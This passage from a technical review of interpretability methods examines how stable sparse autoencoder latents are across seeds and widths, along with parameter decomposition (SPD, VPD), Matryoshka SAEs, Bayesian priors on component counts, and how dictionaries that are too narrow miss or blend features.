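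They repeated the measurement with other values of L0 and other SAE designs:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

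Raising L0 improved the TopK reconstructions but made the latents less stable. The ReLU design was by far the most stable, but its reconstruction was worse. A researcher who picks settings by stability alone would therefore choose a sparser, less accurate dictionary.

With longer training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

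The most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on it had very few stable latents across a wide range of matching thresholds, although automatic descriptions of their latents could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the network learns in training, and a high description score doesn't guarantee that a latent reflects it.

Unstable latents also mattered less for the network's predictions. They were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable latents), so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still worsened the predictions much more.

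Training dozens of seeds takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of L0, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at an L0 of 64 and 56% at 128, but only 3.4% at 256. Most latents at an L0 of 256 were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

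The best single predictor of stability was crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Ranking latents by crowding placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for ranking by how often they were active. A combination of six such statistics reached 87%. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each latent.

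### What happens as the dictionary widens

In an appendix, Gerasimov and colleagues give the stable and unstable shares for three widths in nine layers:

| Model and layer | Stable: 16k | 32k | 64k | Unstable: 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
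| Pythia-160M, 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

If agreement peaked at the right width, the stable share should rise and then fall as width increases. It does so only in layers 7 and 10 of Pythia. In five other layers the share is highest at the smallest width tested, and in the remaining two it is highest at the largest, so any peak in those layers could lie outside the tested range. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the stable share for GPT-2's layer 7 at 16k is 44.7% in the table but 52.2% in the main experiment.

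Shares can also be misleading because the total number of latents changes. In GPT-2's layer 7, the stable share falls slightly between 16k and 64k, but the number of stable latents rises from about 7,300 to 28,300. The number also rises in all the other layers, including Pythia's layer 7, where the stable share drops sharply. The number of reproducible latents therefore shows no sign of reaching a limit.

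In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common between two seeds. Part of this drop may come from training, because wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge and are at a disadvantage when widths are compared after the same number of tokens.

Very small dictionaries can agree closely across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to classify a language model's reasoning steps and found matches for 93.3% of the latents across five seeds. This supports using those 15 categories, but it can't show that the layer has only 15 features.

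### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what the extra latents in a wider dictionary do. They add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

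Testing every combination would take too long, so they use a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, checked this rule by adding each latent from an SAE of 1,536 to one of 768:

| Type according to the rule | Error fell | Error rose |
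|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The rule is reliable for novel latents, but about a third of the latents it classified as reconstruction latents also reduced the error. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%. One novel latent responded to "make sure", while the most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

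When Leask and colleagues replaced latents in a smaller SAE with related reconstruction latents from a larger one, L0 usually fell. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 by making these swaps and adding novel latents, which they found at every doubling. So a wider dictionary captures information the smaller one missed, and usually describes familiar information with fewer active latents.

Some latents may look novel only because the two SAEs were trained from different random seeds. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match, so seed differences explain little of the novelty in the table, where 43% had none. But those were ReLU SAEs, which tend to be stable across seeds. With TopK SAEs like Paulo and Belrose's, most latents may lack a match even at the same width, in which case the shortcut could not separate the effect of width from that of the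 seed.

### Splitting latents into further latents

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

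Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to choose the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which supports their view that many latents in large SAEs are combinations. A sparsity penalty encourages combinations because using one latent for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than using separate ones for "blue" and "square".

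However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A network could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie close to those for science and Germany, so a readable decomposition does not prove that the latent is only a combination of other features.

Peng and colleagues found more continuity between widths in embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. This is compatible with stitching, because common latents can persist while the additional ones represent rarer features or combinations. But it makes it less likely that each width produces an entirely different description.

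### Should agreement be a standard?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality. If latents change with the seed, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and researchers must label them again after every run. Researchers who steer a model by changing a latent also assume that the latent is well defined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

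Song and colleagues measure consistency by pairing latents one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M as in the running example, reached 0.80, using training settings chosen to maximise this score. The score is an average similarity, so it isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of paired latents were. The pairs with the highest cosine similarity averaged 8.3 and those with the lowest averaged 1.7, so agreement in direction reflects agreement in meaning.

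Their TopK SAEs were more consistent than their ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency, so the disagreement may come partly from training and partly from how consistency was measured.

Low agreement between runs can mean that the dictionary is too large or too small. On Song and colleagues' artificial data, with 160 latents for 80 true features, the similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents differed. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs. A dictionary that is too large may therefore contain nearly every feature despite low agreement.

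Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from inconsistency that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete or universal list of features. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful if its parts are stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues object to treating unstable latents as noise. In an artificial example with 32 coordinates, 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more reproducible, but each run divided it into latents differently.

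They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among unstable latents in other runs. But by their measure, these latents fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than a plane, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Any 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a random direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance.

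Shared subspaces could also produce false matches, if a latent in a crowded region passed the 0.7 threshold by resembling the wrong neighbour. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that stable latents do reappear. The test left out unstable latents, so it doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account of them.

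A latent that appears in every run may still not be a feature of the network. PCA has no random seed, so it gives the same components every time at any rank, whether or not the network uses them. SAEs trained with different seeds still share their training data and sparsity rule, and if that rule favours a latent for "blue square", every run may learn it. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also kept the order of the data fixed, which probably made their runs agree more.

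A harder test is to change the data as well. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, 26% to 59% of the latents matched between any two. For PCA, the figure was usually zero and never above 15%.

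## Methods that prune or nest components during training

A researcher can also give a method more components than it should need and let training leave some unused, as in parameter decomposition and some Bayesian models. Another option is to train several dictionary sizes inside one model, as Matryoshka SAEs do.

### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations, to find the network's mechanisms, the separate pieces of computation that it uses on different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component is a set of weights as large as the network. Training pushes the components to have low rank and to add up to the original weights. It also pushes the few most influential components on each input to reproduce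 the network's output without the others.

APD uses a lot of memory, and the researcher has to choose how many components are active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures the incoming activation along the direction v and adds a matching amount of u to the output.

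C can be larger than the rank of W because the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose a 2 × 5 matrix packs five features into two dimensions. Its rank is at most 2, so a singular value decomposition gives at most two components. But the matrix is also the sum of five rank-one matrices, each keeping one of the original columns and with zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is present, the network needs only one of the five.

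SPD trains small networks to predict how much each subcomponent matters for a given input. This causal importance, g, is a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training keeps the decomposed network's output close to the original under this masking. A penalty, β times the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, pushes importance towards zero. A subcomponent with zero importance on every input is unused.

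The random masks discourage SPD from splitting one mechanism into many specialised copies. Suppose a decomposition replaces a weight of 1 with ten copies of it, each for a different context, and adds a correction of −9 to keep the total at 1. On any input, one copy stays on while the other nine and the correction vary at random. The total is still 1 on average, but its standard deviation is about 2.7, so the output is usually badly wrong.

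### Toy networks with known mechanisms

The researchers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. For a network with five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 subcomponents and used five, which matched the five columns almost exactly. APD also found the five directions, but its columns were about 11% too short. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the network, APD failed, while SPD used two more subcomponents for the matrix, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank 2.

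A harder network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD's components often died during training, so Braun and colleagues started with 130 components to recover 100, and with 200 when the neurons were spread over two layers. They often had to tune the settings extensively to get the right solution.

SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons and 50 in the matrix leading out. APD had split the second matrix into about 100, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of the number of active components. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was correct, so this matrix is a weaker test than the others. SPD's results on the networks with two and three layers depended on the random seed.

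### How the count changes with the penalty

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the penalty weight β on the network with 100 functions. When β was too low, several subcomponents in the first matrix were important for the same function. At an intermediate value, each function had its own subcomponent in the first matrix, and the second matrix had 50 subcomponents that were active together. When β was too high, the second matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, importance values fell far below 1, and the reconstruction got worse.

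The stronger penalty raised the count from 50 to about 100, probably because it applies to the subcomponents' importance on each input rather than to the total number of subcomponents. If 50 subcomponents are always active, every input incurs a penalty for all 50. With 100 subcomponents, one for each function, an input that needs one function incurs a penalty for one subcomponent plus small amounts for the others.

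A stronger penalty can also remove subcomponents. Suppose that deleting a subcomponent would cause a squared error of a², and that the errors from different subcomponents simply add up. A random mask between g and 1 then causes an average error of a²(1 − g)²/3. With p = 1, training minimises

βg + a²(1 − g)²/3

and the best importance is

g = 1 − 3β/(2a²)

or zero if this is negative. Importance therefore shrinks as β rises, and the subcomponent drops out when a² falls to 1.5β.

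In this simplified model, β acts as a threshold on the size of a subcomponent's effect. If there is a clear gap between large and small effects, a wide range of penalties gives the same count. But if the i-th largest value of a² is 1/i, the count is about 1/(1.5β), so halving the penalty doubles it. Bushnaq and colleagues note that even a tiny penalty should be enough in an ideal case, where training has no noise or rounding and inactive mechanisms don't affect the output. Real networks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

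### Decomposing a language model

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first decomposed a two-layer network trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. Five of its six query, key and value matrices used one subcomponent each, while the sixth used 11, probably because it had to convey which of 128 possible tokens to repeat. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes and found 96 active subcomponents. More text would probably require more subcomponents.

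*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds masks that an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible. In the example with ten copies, the worst masks would give a total of 10 or −8 instead of 1. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms.

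The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents in 24 matrices and ended with 9,972 live ones, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. The combined rank of these matrices is at most 18,432, so the method could have used more subcomponents than that, but it used just over half that number.

The number of live subcomponents in VPD is much less sensitive to the starting number than the live-latent counts of ordinary dictionaries are. When the starting number ranged from 19,456 to 155,648, or half to four times the original, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. In transcoders trained for comparison, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

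The count still depends on the definition of "live". The main run has 9,972 live subcomponents if the cut-off is an average importance of one in a million, but no more than 7,000 if a live subcomponent must activate at least once per million tokens. The sweep over starting numbers also doesn't test the effect of the penalty on importance, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as one of the most sensitive settings. Too high a value ruins the reconstruction, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once. They consider the starting number less sensitive and recommend starting with too many subcomponents rather than too few, ideally no more than about twice the number needed. A sharp drop in the average importances at the end of a trial run usually shows how many are needed.

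Training runs with different seeds can end with similar numbers of subcomponents but learn different ones. Across five seeds, the average best-match similarity was 0.48 for VPD's output directions and 0.52 for its input directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to reproduce one layer's output reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.35 to 0.44.

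In the same paper, 57.0% of latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, which suggests splitting. The figure for VPD was only 2.7%, but this may be partly because VPD's subcomponents rarely match across runs at all.

The surviving subcomponents also don't explain everything the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those with nonzero importance on each token, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

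### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, often from different matrices, so the number of subcomponents isn't the number of mechanisms. In the SPD toy networks, the researchers could group them by eye. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues used description length, with a total cost of

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens for which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in that group. Merging two groups saves bits when both are important, but adds bits when only one is, because the description then also includes the other.

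The weight α determines how readily groups merge. Take two equally common subcomponents that are important together in a share c of the tokens where either particular one is important. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < (c/(1 − c)) × (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 groups, they merge if c is above 13% at α = 1, but only if it is above 60% at α = 10. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and mostly studied individual subcomponents, which were already fairly interpretable. They also group only subcomponents that are important on the same token, so they can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens.

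### Several sizes in one dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionary sizes at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a list of increasing sizes and requires the first latents, up to each size, to reconstruct the activation on their own. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first m latents (a prefix) as

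x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where the z's are entries of the code and the d's are rows of the dictionary. The loss combines the reconstruction errors for all the sizes. Researchers either fix the sizes before training or draw new ones at random for each batch. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, fixes them at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096.

With those sizes, the first 128 latents contribute to all four reconstructions, while the last 2,048 contribute to only one. An ordinary SAE might replace a latent for punctuation with separate ones for commas and full stops. The smallest prefix of a Matryoshka SAE has little room for such specific latents, so training tends to put broad latents there and specific ones after it.

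*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka sparse autoencoders tend to be at or near the best at identifying a concept from a few latents, and at removing a chosen concept or a misleading correlation. Their performance holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows, but some latents may still be redundant or combine several concepts.

Nesting increases training time modestly. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that each training step took about 1.25 times as long for Matryoshka TopK SAEs, and that this ratio was lower for sparser codes and larger models. If training time is proportional to width, training the four *SynthSAEBench* sizes separately would take about 1.66 times as long as training the largest alone. At a ratio of 1.25, nesting them would save about a quarter of that time.

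Nesting also complicates reviving dead latents. The usual revival loss uses the full dictionary's error, which is much smaller than a small prefix's error. *SynthSAEBench* instead uses a separate revival loss for each prefix and reports better results, especially at low L0.

A single run gives an error for each size, but the researcher still has to choose one. In the progressive-coding paper, the sparsity limit applies only to the full code, so its prefixes can have different L0 values. Differences in their errors can then reflect both width and sparsity, as they can for separately trained dictionaries.

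### Priors that allow unlimited components

Bayesian models can treat the number of components as unknown. A common choice is the Indian buffet process, a prior that compares data points to diners and components to dishes. The first diner takes α dishes on average. Each later diner, the n-th in line, takes existing dishes in proportion to their popularity and then adds an average of α/n new ones. Every diner ends up with an average of α dishes, and the expected total after N diners is

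α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

as *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) explains. The total has no upper limit, but it is always finite for a finite amount of data.

Choosing α to get a certain sparsity therefore also sets the number of components expected under the prior. If α is 80, to match the 80 active latents in the running example, the expected number is about 1,150 for a million tokens and 1,650 for 500 million. For the expected number to reach 16,384 in 500 million tokens, α would have to be about 795, which would also mean an expected 795 active components per token. The data can override the prior.

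*Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling* (2010) used this prior to infer the number of factors in gene expression data. Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, applied it to biological data and text. *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition* (2018) used it in neural networks to infer which of the initial components each network needed.

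In practice, an "infinite" number of components means a very large starting number, as *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) points out. The limit can also be small. To avoid an overcomplete representation, *Variational Bayesian Sequence-to-Sequence Networks for Memory-Efficient Sign Language Translation* (2021) allows no more components than input coordinates.

### Variational sparse autoencoders

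Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a Bayesian-style SAE on the activations of a one-layer language model. The encoder gives each latent a mean and a variance, samples a value from that distribution, and keeps the 256 largest values. A penalty pulls the distributions towards a standard normal. Baker and Li hoped the noise would encourage broader latents, which might let researchers control how general the latents are more directly than by changing the dictionary size. They still set the dictionary size by hand, at 2,048.

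The noise reduced explained variance from 90.0% for an ordinary TopK SAE to 32.9%, and removing the penalty raised it only to 35.1%. The noise was far larger than the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out, so two runs of the same trained SAE on the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped only slightly more than random sets would.

With the variance fixed and no sampling, the method is equivalent to a TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared size of the code. This penalty favours spreading one direction over several latents, because two identical latents with value c/2 incur half the total penalty of a single latent with value c.

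The penalty also raised the number of latents the SAE used regularly from about 500 to close to 2,048, at the same width. Without it, 75.4% of the latents were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if the SAE used all latents equally. With it, almost none were that rare, but explained variance fell from 90.0% to 84.6%.

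## What a dictionary that is too small misses or blends

A dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features must leave some features out, usually the rare ones. The latents it does learn can also be wrong, because training mixes pieces of the missing features into latents for features that tend to occur with the missing ones.

### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The most detailed evidence on missing features comes from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The team counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is calculated from their figures.

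| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a concept had its own latent by giving Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

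That dictionary missed the other boroughs even though about 22 million of its latents were dead. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce that number. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training is only part of the problem for SAEs that penalise the sum of the code's entries. When the dictionary's directions are strongly correlated, the best sparse code becomes unstable and hard for a simple encoder to compute, which leaves some latents unused.

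Templeton and colleagues compared coverage with frequency, the share of tokens that mention a concept, for 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. When they multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided, so the chance that a concept has a latent depends mainly on this product.

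### A concept seen once in ten million tokens

For a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, f is 0.0000001. The three dictionaries give these values:

| Live latents | fM | Chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 0.10 | well below 50% |
| 2.7 million | 0.27 | below 50% |
| 11.7 million | 1.17 | somewhat above 50% |

An even chance requires slightly fewer than 10 million live latents, or about 29 million latents in total if 65% of them are dead.

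The total number of latents needed to capture a concept rises faster than the concept's rarity, because the share of dead latents grows with dictionary width. Across the three dictionaries, the number of live latents grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the width. A concept seen once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents, which would take roughly 19 billion latents in total if this trend continued. Better training could lower that number a lot.

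A wider dictionary also needs more data. If a feature must appear a fixed number of times in training for an SAE to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, so the SAE didn't learn a latent for them, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed a bird with purple underparts. Adding latents would probably not have helped without more pictures of such birds.

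The estimate is rough for other reasons too. It comes from one layer of one model, and the concepts were mostly things a single word can name. Templeton and colleagues measured frequency by searching for the word, so the count for the element lead includes other uses of "lead". They also trained the SAEs on text much like Sonnet's training data, so a concept may lack a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in Sonnet's. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

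A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But smaller dictionaries do miss some information, since stitching found novel latents each time the dictionary doubled in size.

### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for missing features in what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which they call dark matter. A missing feature should leave a recognisable trace there. Suppose an activation is x = 3g₁ + 2g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the dictionary contains only g₁. The error is 2g₂, which equals

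(x·g₂)g₂

This is a linear function of x, so a linear regression can learn to predict the error from the activation.

Engels and colleagues fitted such regressions for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on held-out tokens. The regressions predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, at 70% to 95%. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so reconstructions that are too short aren't the main reason the error is predictable. They could still account for part of it, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations.

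In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part, called nonlinear error, made up a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. Only the linear part shrank, as it should if widening the dictionary adds missing features. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, although few SAEs were available for comparison. Wide and narrow dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

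To test whether the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A better encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Both parts worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

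The size of the linear part of an SAE's error doesn't measure how much the dictionary is missing, because some linear error would remain at any width. Engels and colleagues' fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear part. They suggest that activations have a dense component that no sparse dictionary can learn, which would also help explain the constant in Gao and colleagues' scaling law. Their method for separating linear from nonlinear error worked on artificial activations built from a real SAE's latents but failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how the true features are arranged.

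### Why latents blend correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the latents that a narrow dictionary does learn. Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1 when present, and an SAE with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

A short calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose the latent has a value of 1 when f₁ is present and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of tokens with f₁ that also contain f₂, and q the share of tokens without f₁ that contain f₂. Squared error is lowest when each reconstruction equals the average of the activations it stands for. The average activation without f₁ is qf₂, so this becomes the decoder's constant offset. The average activation with f₁ is f₁ + pf₂, so the latent's direction has to supply the difference:

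f₁ + (p − q)f₂

The latent therefore includes some of f₂ whenever the two features are correlated. The table applies this to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested:

| Relationship | p | q | Calculated amount of f₂ | In the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| f₂ appears only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter as much as f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | some, with a weak sparsity penalty |
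| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount |

In the second case, f₁ is present in a quarter of tokens. The correct direction gives an average squared error of 0.05 per token, and the blended one gives 0.04. The blended latent has the lower error because it reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly, so training favors it. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature hedging".

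The calculation holds the encoder fixed and leaves out the sparsity penalty. In their experiments, a stronger penalty removed the blending when the features were positively correlated. A latent that also responds to f₂ becomes active on tokens that contain only f₂, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty doesn't help when f₂ never appears without f₁, because responding to f₂ then doesn't activate the latent on any additional tokens. It doesn't help with negative correlation either, since a negative amount of f₂ never makes the latent more active.

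With a second latent, the SAE recovered the two features exactly in both the positively and negatively correlated cases, even under the weak penalty that had allowed blending before. This is good evidence that the missing latent caused the blending, at least in this toy model.

Larger artificial examples don't always behave this way. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data designed to show when features that appear together merge into one latent. None of the SAEs merged features, but none recovered the whole dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with their closest feature, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, but they show that training can miss the lowest-loss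 solution, so a calculation like the one above may not predict what a real SAE learns.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for a side effect of hedging. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, that part should disappear from the latent once the feature has a latent of its own.

They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the extra latents, then took the difference between the original latents' directions in the two versions. Their measure, the hedging degree, is the average length of this difference's projection onto the space spanned by the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

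Hedging degree was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested.

Part of this trend may come from the measure. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so an average latent in the wide dictionary is likely to move less. Random directions are also an easy baseline to exceed, as they were for groups of related latents. A value slightly above zero could therefore occur without any hedging.

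In one example, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to respond to CSS files (which control a web page's appearance) in HTML code. Among the existing latents, the one that responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link CSS files, lost the most of the new latent's direction. We would expect this from hedging, because the "rel" latent would have included some of the CSS direction while CSS had no latent of its own.

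Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem, because their smallest prefixes are narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues gave each prefix about 0.75 times the loss weight of the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores compared with both equal weights and an ordinary SAE.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still blend features if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from five features, with two present on average. One was positively correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents (L0) over a batch, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature, even though training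 started from the correct dictionary.

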